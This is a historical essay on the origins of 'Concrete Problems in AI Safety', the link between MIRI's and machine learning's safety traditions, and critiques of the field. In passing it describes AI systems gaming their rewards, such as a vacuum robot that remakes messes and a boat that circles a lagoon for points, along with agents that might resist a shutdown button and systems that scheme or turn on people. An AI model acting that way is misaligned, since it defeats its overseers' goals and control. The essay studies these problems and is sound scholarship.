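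The robot that makes messes in order to clean them up closely resembles an example in the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) repeat the example in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Amodei and colleagues cite that article for other reasons but give no source for their robot.

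The article first appeared in a magazine in 2015, and an earlier draft was the basis for the open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Russell and colleagues also gave a compact description of how a carefully checked system can still go wrong. An engineer who verifies a system proves a statement of the form:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

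A system can be harmful even when the proof is correct. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when a robot that learned in a factory is used in an office. Or the system may meet the requirements ψ, but ψ may be the wrong requirements, as with the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. This distinction between false assumptions and wrong requirements is close to the one Amodei and colleagues drew a year later between systems that learn badly and systems with the wrong objective. They may have borrowed it, but they could easily have reached it independently, because machine-learning researchers routinely separate the objective from the learning.

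Russell and colleagues had already put the two traditions in one document. Their short-term priorities include verified software and human control of vehicles and weapons, and their long-term priorities include verifying machines that modify themselves, a problem MIRI was studying. They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely.

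According to a footnote in the section on scalable oversight, the discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" that Christiano, one of the authors, published on his blog, *AI Control*. The authors also say that the blog and a June 2015 post by Steinhardt, on long-term and short-term challenges to AI safety, inspired parts of the paper. The other ten works cited in the section are on machine learning, including a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton on programs that delegate tasks to smaller programs. The section therefore took its concern about supervision from Christiano and its methods from machine learning, his colleagues' field.

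The earlier writers had no visible influence on the remaining two problems. The section on distributional shift draws on econometrics from the 1940s and 1950s and on Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural experiments, in which he considered what a plot would have yielded under a different treatment. Several references are to the authors' own research, such as Steinhardt's on estimating a system's error rate without labelled data, and a speech recogniser that Amodei had helped to build. The recogniser did better on unfamiliar recordings because the team had trained it on many different kinds.

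A reference list can also understate how much a paper took from earlier work. On the problem of shutting down an agent, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites two papers from 2016, one of them by Orseau and Armstrong, but not the earlier "Corrigibility" paper, which Armstrong also co-wrote. One defence it suggests against reward hacking is "variable indifference", which would make an agent pursue its reward without trying to change the reward function. The name and the idea resemble Armstrong's utility indifference, which the paper cites only in its review of related efforts. Another suggested defence, the "trip wire", has the same name as a safeguard in *Superintelligence*, but the paper gives no reference for it. These may be independent inventions, but Amodei and colleagues had plainly read Armstrong and Bostrom, so the 15 per cent is probably too low as a measure of what they took.

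### An argument with Yudkowsky

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting and brought Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements the following January, which describes all three visitors as members of the effective altruism community. The participants edited the 62-page transcript for clarity and privacy, so its wording is approximate.

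Much of the argument concerned what Yudkowsky called context change. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) released with the summary, he says a system may work 10,000 times in simulation and then fail in the real world, because the real case is not drawn from the same distribution. Statisticians know this as distributional shift. Yudkowsky did not invent the idea, but he thought that, for a system, becoming superintelligent would be a far greater shift than any that ordinary testing covers.

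He gave the example of a system that learns to make people happy when it can only do so by making them smile. It passes every test. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and fills the universe with them. Steinhardt thought such a system would be "extraordinarily dysfunctional". Amodei agreed that it was strange, because the system would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place, and he didn't see why its goal would be so crude. Yudkowsky replied that the system did understand the difference, but the programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do because they had only watched its behaviour.

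The summary records that Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failure implausible. Less than three years later they co-wrote a paper centred on a similar failure, though its example was bleach poured down a drain rather than a universe filled with smiling faces. The two positions are compatible, since a person can believe that simple systems game their rewards and doubt that a system clever enough to threaten humanity would have such a crude goal. Still, Amodei and Steinhardt had heard the argument about wrong objectives from Yudkowsky himself, and had argued against it.

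Amodei asked about a system that had learned in a virtual world and carried false assumptions into the real one. Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't sound like a very world-ending AI". He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, so a system with badly wrong beliefs either corrects them or stops working, whereas a wrong goal produces no such signal. Amodei suspected that many dangerous systems would make mistakes about the world first, so people would never face the worse mistakes.

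That disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2016 paper simply translated Yudkowsky's ideas. Side effects and reward hacking are failures of the kind he feared. Distributional shift, as the paper presents it, is mostly the kind he dismissed, in which a system misunderstands its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues listed both kinds together. Steinhardt had argued for doing so in 2013, when he asked why Yudkowsky thought that ordinary changes in the world and changes caused by superintelligence posed fundamentally different problems. Yudkowsky conceded that the problems were similar at a deep enough level, and said this was the only reason for hope.

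Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also discussed the shutdown button, which Yudkowsky offered as an open problem a year before MIRI announced the "Corrigibility" paper. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and must stop when the input is a one. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it constrained the computer without guaranteeing anything about the agent's reasons. He wanted an agent that could block the button but chose not to. Steinhardt thought it premature to study the question before anyone could properly describe how an agent reasons about the world it is part of, which may explain why Amodei and colleagues later called shutdown an interesting problem "in its own right" but did not pursue it.

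The most direct link between the meeting and the paper is the way the paper presents its problems. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI had to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before academics could take it up. Amodei disagreed, saying that if someone explained in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, researchers would work out the rest themselves. Amodei and Steinhardt took that approach in the 2016 paper, describing the problems informally, with few equations and a cleaning robot as the running example.

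On 21 January 2014 Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again. According to MIRI's (2014) published paraphrase of the conversation, Steinhardt said he would introduce AI safety by pointing to the harm done by poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser answered that he had once drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited by the framing. Amodei and colleagues later defined accidents in terms of poor design and gave growing autonomy as a reason to study them. Steinhardt had therefore worked out the paper's way of introducing the subject two and a half years before it appeared, while advising MIRI on how to reach other researchers, and had suggested it to MIRI rather than taking it from them.

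### Amodei's own account

On 31 August 2016, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute published a conversation between Amodei and Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). She had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed that speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but then described problems of control and transparency that would also matter in the long term.

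When Baum asked Amodei how he had become interested in safety, Amodei began with his work on speech recognition at Baidu and Google. He said a recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms can be almost as good as a person, but do terribly with an accent or background noise. He also mentioned that Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, which he blamed on a combination of the classifier and its training data. His interest grew when he turned to reinforcement learning, because those systems were beginning to control physical things, such as the power supply of Google's data centres.

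He then described two bodies of work behind the paper. The first was the machine-learning literature. He found a fair amount there on each kind of failure, but it was scattered, often tied to one application, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. The second "stream" was the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and warned about machines smarter than people. He found their work thought-provoking, but believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system that people had already built. Between these "two poles" he saw a "middle space" for principled thinking about systems that exist or soon will.

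This is good evidence for the combined account, because it comes from the paper's lead author and he names both sources without prompting. It also fits the references, where machine-learning works greatly outnumber the others. It is less reliable on the order of events. Amodei told Baum that his interest in AI safety started with brittle speech recognisers and their deployment, and said he had been working in AI for a couple of years. But he was still a biophysicist in 2013, when he spent hours arguing with Yudkowsky about whether advanced AI would be safe. Perhaps he meant his interest in doing safety research himself. Even so, "aware of" Yudkowsky's work understates that meeting, and someone who read only the interview would think the engineering concerns came first.

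The speech recognisers remain the best evidence that the paper's ideas arose independently of Bostrom. Some of its authors had met the problem in their own work, where they could notice wrong transcripts without having read him. As a demonstration project, the paper proposed a speech system that detects when it is uncertain.

Amodei also said that journalists treated the paper as the work of serious engineers. Etzioni, who had criticised worries about superintelligence, said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". People who worried about long-term risks liked the paper too. Amodei argued that many of their fears could be seen as cases of the problems it described, especially side effects and reward hacking. If a system more powerful than people had those problems, he said, some of Bostrom's scenarios would follow. He called his disagreement with the AI safety community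 "more tactical". He was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, but wanted problems that he could test, so that each experiment would show which part of a worry was real.

Amodei described the difference as tactical, which he would not have done if he saw the 2016 paper as an entirely separate line of work. By saying that he disagreed with "the AI safety community", he also treated that community as one that existed before him and to which he did not quite belong.

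### Friends and funders

Christiano had the closest ties to MIRI. In the 2013 transcript, Muehlhauser says that someone called Paul is developing a "probabilistic metamathematics" that came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. The transcript omits his surname, but the work matches a 2013 paper on truth in probabilistic logic that Christiano wrote with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. "Concrete Problems" thanks Herreshoff, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and three people who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute: Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Dewey.

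The 2016 paper also thanks Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba and Ian Goodfellow, who all worked on the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples. People from both traditions therefore saw the work early, although the acknowledgements don't show whether or how they influenced it.

The money also came from both sides. Google Brain employed three of the six authors and encouraged them to publish. The Future of Life Institute supported Christiano with a grant from its 2015 competition, which Musk's 10 million dollars had made possible. Karnofsky, who by then led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, wrote about the paper the week it came out. He said that four of the authors were "friends and technical advisors" of his organisation, and that the paper showed the sort of research he would be most excited to fund. He did not say that he had paid for any of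 it, and the acknowledgements list no grant from his organisation. His post is evidence that a funder concerned with the risks of advanced AI saw the paper from the start as serving that cause.

### One map for two traditions

Six months later, Richard Mallah's survey for the Future of Life Institute, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), presented the two lines of research side by side as a single field. Mallah prepared it for a conference that January and wrote that it "borrows heavily" from four documents: MIRI's agenda on the mathematics of agents, MIRI's agenda on machine learning, "Concrete Problems", and the institute's own earlier research priorities. Soares, Taylor, Armstrong and Christiano were among those who gave him comments.

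Mallah aimed to map the whole field, and he grouped topics by subject, regardless of where they came from. He put scalable oversight under "Control" with corrigibility and utility indifference, which suits its origin in Christiano's essays, and distributional shift under the management of uncertainty. He put the Löbian obstacle under "Foundations". This is the problem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot establish that everything it proves is true, which matters if a machine has to confirm that its own successor can be trusted. Nothing in the 2016 paper resembles that topic, so the traditions did not overlap completely even in his map.

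The survey is better evidence of what happened after June 2016 than of where the paper's ideas came from. The institute had organised the Puerto Rico conference and paid for both kinds of research, so it had reason to present them as one subject. Mallah called the field young and most of its techniques exploratory. He recommended a portfolio of approaches because researchers were working from very different assumptions.

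His outline also shows how quickly the ideas' origins could be lost. Safe exploration did not come from the earlier writers in the 2016 references, but Mallah placed it under "Domesticity", Bostrom's word for giving a machine modest goals, within the larger heading "Averting Instrumental Incentives". A newcomer who used the outline in 2017 would have taken the rover that must not get stuck on Mars for an example of Bostrom's problem.

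## Why some introductions leave the earlier writers out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but some later introductions leave out one or both. Hendrycks's textbook and *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, for example, omit Yudkowsky. The reason could be scholarly, since a person can define reward hacking and run experiments on it without having read anything about superintelligence. It could also be strategic. Many machine-learning researchers distrusted talk of extinction, and a writer who wanted their help might have avoided the subject.

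### What the 2016 authors said

Olah gave the scholarly reason for the omission when he announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June 2016. He called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, and argued that people should ground their concerns in real machine-learning research. He described the five problems as minor today but important for future systems. He credited machine-learning researchers with already having thought quite a bit about most of them, and named nobody who had written about superintelligence.

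Olah's complaint fits the public argument over *Superintelligence* better than it fits the technical work. Soares and his colleagues had already proved theorems about the shutdown button, and their claims were precise even though the agent was hypothetical. The post was also a company's announcement to the general public, so we wouldn't expect it to review the literature or reveal private motives.

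Christiano and Greg Brockman had announced the same paper a day earlier in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They acknowledged that many of the problems were not new, and pointed to a recent paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as a sign of growing interest in safety among machine-learning researchers. They also wrote that many of these researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. The two short announcements differed on whether to mention Bostrom's colleagues, and nothing in the paper required either choice.

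Amodei gave both kinds of reason in July 2017, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, a podcast interview with Wiblin (2017) for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His scholarly objection was to the AI safety community's work, which he had known for a while but did not find actionable. People in that community talked very abstractly about utility functions and incentives, and he felt they were making assumptions nobody discussed. He also said that machine-learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines that would rise up and attack their creators, and that even those who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed that fear. He wanted to show that people could make systems more reliable without preying on it. The research could still point towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), he said, but researchers shouldn't make every other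 word "AGI".

His examples show that readers need little from the earlier writers to understand the problems. In one, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon full of targets, circled there, and never finished the race. Anyone who watches the boat can understand reward hacking, which is a good reason to teach the problem without Bostrom but a weaker reason to leave him and others out of its history. A student who had seen only the boat would not know that several people had already written papers about agents that tamper with their own rewards.

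Amodei set extreme scenarios aside, but he did not think them impossible. He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that this was likely, but he thought it was worth taking precautions, just as it is worth putting a fire alarm in a building.

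### One list for two audiences

Hendrycks has been more open about strategy. In the fifth of their *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts, published on a forum for effective altruists, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022) went back over many of the subjects in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", the 2021 revision of the concrete problems. They made a few additions and said openly how each topic might help to prevent extinction. They explained that the 2021 paper was for academic readers, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

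Hendrycks gave more detail in a comment on the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest for people who follow alignment research. He and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and they left existential risk implicit or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. The paper also uses systems theory, the study of how complex systems behave, to support the worry that a trained system may come to pursue a goal of its own, which alignment researchers call inner optimization. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose this argument because they expected other people to find it more convincing.

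He then explained how each problem relates to existential risk. The table lists some of his reasons beside the examples given to academic readers.

| Problem | Example for academic readers | Reason in terms of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual events | A driverless car has to recognise a tilted stop sign | A powerful system that meets something new may start pursuing the wrong thing |
| Hidden behaviour | A face-recognition system admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery | A system that has seemed cooperative may turn on people |
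| Cybersecurity | Machine learning finds and repairs weaknesses in software | Weak software may let advanced models spread, which could be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

The examples in the middle column are honest reasons to do the research, and most engineers would accept them. But a reader of the paper would not learn how much the right-hand column mattered to Hendrycks, who would have enjoyed discussing at length how detecting unfamiliar inputs reduces existential risk.

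Hendrycks wrote both explanations for people who already worried about extinction. Some of them may have doubted that ordinary machine-learning research deserved their support, so he had a reason to stress the motive that the paper played down. But anyone can check his claims about the paper's wording, and his three co-authors could contradict the rest.

He wrote this way to attract many more researchers. He thought the problems in the paper would take thousands of them, so discussion of safety could not stay within the small effective altruism community. He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He expected that an agenda about AGI alone would never attract that many and that most academics would not consider it. He preferred to draw people in with interesting problems and to make safety work prestigious, rather than persuade them with philosophical arguments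 about alignment. If the field could not get researchers to deal with existing risks, he thought, it would have even more trouble with unfamiliar ones. A larger community could also make safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to use them.

Whether the argument works depends on which problems the newcomers choose. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, all working only on the problems most relevant to extinction, a broad appeal attracts 3,000 more. If a tenth of the newcomers choose those problems, the number of people working on them quadruples, but if none do, the field becomes 31 times as large with almost no benefit to its original purpose.

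Hendrycks and Woodside's ratings of each topic give some reason for concern. They thought machine-learning researchers already knew adversarial robustness well. But only a handful of people were working on what they called power-averseness, which means training systems not to gain more power than they need, and nobody was working on systems that could do research in moral philosophy. They expected honesty in AI to attract people soon because it was "a very easy sell". These ratings came within about a year of the paper, too early to judge the strategy, but they suggest that an appeal based on interesting problems draws people first to the topics that are easiest to sell.

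### What happened to the term "AI safety"

David Krueger makes a broader claim, about the whole community that worries about extinction from AI. He is an AI researcher who was a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, and he counts himself a long-time member of that community. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the name "AI safety" was taken up around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by broadening it to include such things as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives "Concrete Problems" as an example.

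Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded but had drawbacks. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People in Krueger's community had popularised the longer term to resist this dilution. Researchers also used to divide the subject into short-term and long-term safety. This grouped fairness research with research on car crashes, although the two fields were almost entirely separate, and made extinction sound far away. More recently, Krueger writes, the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, weapons and extinction. Even so, he thinks the confusion has not seriously damaged debates about AI safety.

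Gal's case shows where Krueger and Hendrycks differ. Hendrycks had asked people in the alignment community to welcome excellent researchers who did not share their philosophy, and Gal, a research director at a government institute, is about as much as he could have hoped for. Krueger sees Gal as evidence that the name had stopped conveying what its users meant by it.

Krueger's history is less reliable than his account of the drawbacks. Muehlhauser was using "AI safety" for the Singularity Institute's subject in 2012, so the phrase was not new in 2015, though it may have become the field's usual name about then. Krueger has also misremembered a related date. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of these years, he corrects an earlier post that implied Stuart Russell began speaking about extinction only after *Superintelligence* came out. Russell had done so at a conference in 2013.

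The memoir is more convincing about the hostility that such a strategy would have had to overcome. Krueger recalls that machine-learning researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy and Russell as a relic of AI before machine learning. By 2016 they were more polite. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe their own research. He credits "Concrete Problems" and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference with bringing the subject "some legitimacy". His account is evidence that they had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

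Steinhardt's advice to MIRI in January 2014 is better evidence of intention, because he and Muehlhauser were already thinking about how to present the subject to outsiders more than two years before the paper. But they were only two people, and neither proposed concealing the worry about extinction.

Not all of the earlier writers objected to the result. In the summer of 2016 MIRI called "Concrete Problems" a "very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter. Yudkowsky did complain about the breadth of the term "AI safety" in a 2024 interview (Albergotti 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He wanted different names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. "Concrete Problems" did not cause that particular confusion, since it treated fairness as a separate subject.

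While "safety" was becoming broader, people who worried about extinction adopted the word "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, traces the word from a phrase in a November 2014 essay by Russell to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Christiano in 2016. It became popular in 2018, when a newsletter and a forum used it in their names. By 2021 Krueger was writing in his doctoral thesis that it was more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk. A newcomer who searches only for "AI safety" might therefore miss some of the earlier writers, without anyone having decided to leave them out.

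### Reasons that need no strategy

In 2020 Krueger had offered explanations of a different kind. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested four possible reasons:

- Existential safety concerns so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher to pursue.
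- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm that their work might do.
- Most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and authors tend to explain it through those to be concrete.
- Science fiction made the idea popular before serious inquiry did, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

The third reason is close to the scholarly explanation, because an author can pick a concrete example without hiding anything. Critch and Krueger approved of this choice, since shared problems could lead people with different worries to work together. The fourth resembles the strategic explanation, but here the academic avoids a subject for fear of ridicule rather than to recruit colleagues. The list does not include a deliberate effort to win respectability, which Krueger later made the centre of his history. Critch and Krueger offered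 all four only as factors that might have mattered.

One of the agendas they compared is MIRI's 2014 agenda on aligning superintelligence. MIRI had always been open about its fear of extinction. If even its technical agenda did not discuss the subject at length, ordinary habits of technical writing may explain much of its absence elsewhere, although MIRI too wanted academic readers by then.

The evidence is strongest for the two papers whose lead authors have explained their choices. Amodei and Hendrycks each said that what machine-learning researchers thought, or would accept, affected how they wrote. Krueger was describing many people's motives from memory, and he presents his claim as his own view. Amodei and Hendrycks deserve more trust than he does, but only about their own papers. Their statements don't explain why somebody teaching a course years later leaves Yudkowsky off the reading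 list.

### What instructors say

One instructor did explain the syllabus for a graduate course on alignment, taught in winter 2024. According to *About This Course*, the field had mostly developed outside the academic mainstream, and many of its foundational ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. The instructor therefore used papers like those at large machine-learning conferences wherever possible. Students presented papers on well-covered topics such as robustness, and the instructor lectured on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. As far as the instructor knew, this was only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course.

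A policy like this can remove the early writers from a reading list while keeping their ideas. About half the course was on idealised models of powerful systems, such as perfect planners. The instructor chose these models because people can often make precise statements about them, then change the assumptions to see whether the conclusions still hold. Bostrom and the researchers at MIRI had worked in much the same way. Someone who saw only the reading list could mistake a shortage of suitable papers for a wish to avoid the subject.

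The order of topics can be just as hard to interpret. *Intro to ML Safety*, the course Hendrycks designed, begins with deep learning and the analysis of hazards and leaves existential risk until its last part. Given Kuhn's view of textbooks, we would expect this order in a course built on machine-learning experiments. It also suits Hendrycks's strategy, because students work on familiar risks before they reach the unfamiliar one.

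In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) told prospective students that his Harvard course in the autumn of 2025 would concentrate on measurement and scale. He emphasized measurement because, he wrote, AI researchers had repeatedly found that they could improve on an objective once they could measure it. He also wanted to ask whether each safety problem and remedy would get better or worse as systems grew. To apply, students had to replicate a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in others.

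The strategic explanation does not fit Barak well. He opened the announcement with predictions for the next decade that ranged from utopia to catastrophe, so he was not afraid of putting students off. He left out MIRI's mathematical work on how an agent can reason about one smarter than itself because its method was mathematical, not empirical. When someone suggested adding it, he replied that the question was close to his own research but that he planned to keep the course very empirical. His students could probably have followed the mathematics, since *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), the course's official page, asked for proficiency with proofs.

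The reading Barak set before the second lecture included a 2016 text by Yudkowsky on how fast AI might take off. Barak announced the reading on LessWrong in *boazbarak's Shortform*, where a reader reported that the link was dead and that they had looked briefly for the text on the forum's wiki without finding it.

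## What critics make of the field's origins

Some writers leave Yudkowsky and LessWrong out of introductions to AI safety because they want sceptical readers to take the subject seriously, while the field's harshest critics cite them as a reason to distrust it. The philosopher Émile Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". Torres coined the acronym for a group of ideologies, including rationalism, that Torres regards as dangerous. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a LessWrong member also wrote that AI safety "emerged from the rat/EA communities", meaning the rationalists and effective altruists, but thought those communities had done a pretty good job.

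Agreement between a critic and an admirer is weaker evidence here than it would normally be, because Torres, the critic, spent ten years inside the movement, working largely on AI safety, and probably learned the history from people who were proud of it.

### An epistemic community

When Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting a tight group of people at AI events who shared an interest in AI safety that few others had. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the community a great deal of money, which later turned out to be the proceeds of fraud. Ahmed told Hendrix that she wanted to see what such a close-knit and well-placed group would do with it. She and her colleagues published their findings in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the online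 journal *First Monday*.

They call AI safety an epistemic community, meaning that its members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. In their view, effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one community. They studied four activities that sustain it: forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

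To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job building language models, and reads papers from the forums in the evenings. Only later does the student realise that the same community is influencing industry, universities and governments. Other people become involved through funding. Ahmed said some professors accepted FTX money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

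Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published the abstract for a talk on this work. According to the abstract, members of the community will keep influencing the debate about AI because they now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so evaluating their claims requires understanding the culture behind them.

Ahmed and her colleagues describe one community closely and deliberately leave out others, including AI ethics. They can show how AI safety recruits and persuades people, but not whether it does so differently from other young fields, which also have meetings, patrons and advice for students. They don't say whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and their description would be equally accurate either way.

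### From Galton to artificial general intelligence

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), published in the same journal, Timnit Gebru and Torres make a much stronger claim, tracing the wish to build artificial general intelligence to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians want humanity to spread through space and become something more than human, and cosmists want much the same. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson joined the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

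*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains how Gebru and Torres connect these beliefs to eugenics. They describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres link the two through transhumanism, which eugenicists first developed, and argue that the other six ideologies grew out of it or share its members. They draw on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and organisations, and earlier histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

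They also argue that the old attitudes persist. They quote offensive statements by prominent people, point to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence, and note how much the community cares about IQ. They describe the community's view of the future as religious in form, with a paradise if people build the machine correctly and an apocalypse if they don't.

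Nobody disputes the link to the extropians, because Muehlhauser had already included them in his own history of the Singularity Institute. The evidence for the earlier link, through the biologist Julian Huxley, is weaker. Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism", but Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Showing influence across those thirty years would take more evidence of who read whom. Quotations from prominent people show that some of them held ugly views, but not how common those views are among people who work on AI safety.

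The history also has less to do with AI safety than people who cite it sometimes suggest. Gebru and Torres wrote about the race to build AGI and acknowledged that many people who work on it don't share these ideologies. They argue that safety gives companies cover, because a company that warns of extinction can call itself a safety organisation while it releases harmful products and gathers power.

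Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the field's history. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended use, and that a system meant to do everything has no specific use to test it against. They conclude that such a system cannot be made safe, and urge researchers to build tools with defined tasks. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue in which the paper appeared, gave Hendrix the example of a system that only diagnoses disease.

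### Race in 2,182 safety papers

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro take the genealogy further. They describe Gebru and Torres as having traced the AI safety movement's intellectual lineage to eugenics, and they conclude that AI safety neglects racism against Black people because of its origins, not by accident. Their theory comes from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for humanity. Silva and Oduro expect a field that speaks of saving humanity to make the same mistake.

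They tested this on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to classify the titles and abstracts. They said in advance which results would count against their claim. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

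Part of that contrast comes from the definitions. The models had to put each paper into exactly one class, with discrimination under ethics and misalignment, misuse and loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have gone into ethics, whatever its writers called it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision.

Other results are harder to explain that way. Only three of the 254 papers about race described racial harm in the language of safety, but machine-learning research as a whole neglects race too. Silva and Oduro found 55 per cent of the 254 papers at the three ethics conferences, which leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven, or one in 600. Most of the research at those seven has nothing to do with Yudkowsky or transhumanism. AI safety may therefore have inherited its neglect of race from computer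 science and not from eugenics, and counting papers cannot show which.

Companies' safety rules are better evidence that the boundary has consequences. They list the dangerous AI abilities that would lead a company to add safeguards, and most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere.

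### A field that grew up apart

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reaches a milder conclusion from the same starting point. According to the article, researchers who worried about extinction had good reasons to leave the universities. Academics mostly considered them a fringe group, could not afford to train the largest models, and published too slowly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. So the community built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish.

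The article argues that the community lost outside scrutiny in the process. Its members often live, work and date within the same circle in Berkeley, San Francisco or London. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Even researchers who work professionally on alignment must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Newcomers sometimes reinvent methods that language researchers already had. A group of critics has also compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists saw what they hoped to see.

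Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. That makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostile, but it also illustrates the problem, since even a critical account of the field's funding depended on it.

According to the article's short history, alignment grew from Yudkowsky's work, Bostrom popularised the paperclip machine in a 2003 paper, and Stuart Russell founded a centre on human-compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The article doesn't mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that year. This may be because its subject is alignment, but the omission makes the field look more separate from mainstream machine learning than it was.

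The article's examples of insularity nevertheless include two of the six people who wrote the machine-learning account's founding paper, Christiano and Amodei. Christiano founded the organisation from which the evaluation group METR emerged, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Hendrycks blames the fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a network computes its answers, partly on the leaders of Anthropic, the company that Amodei runs.

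### Replies

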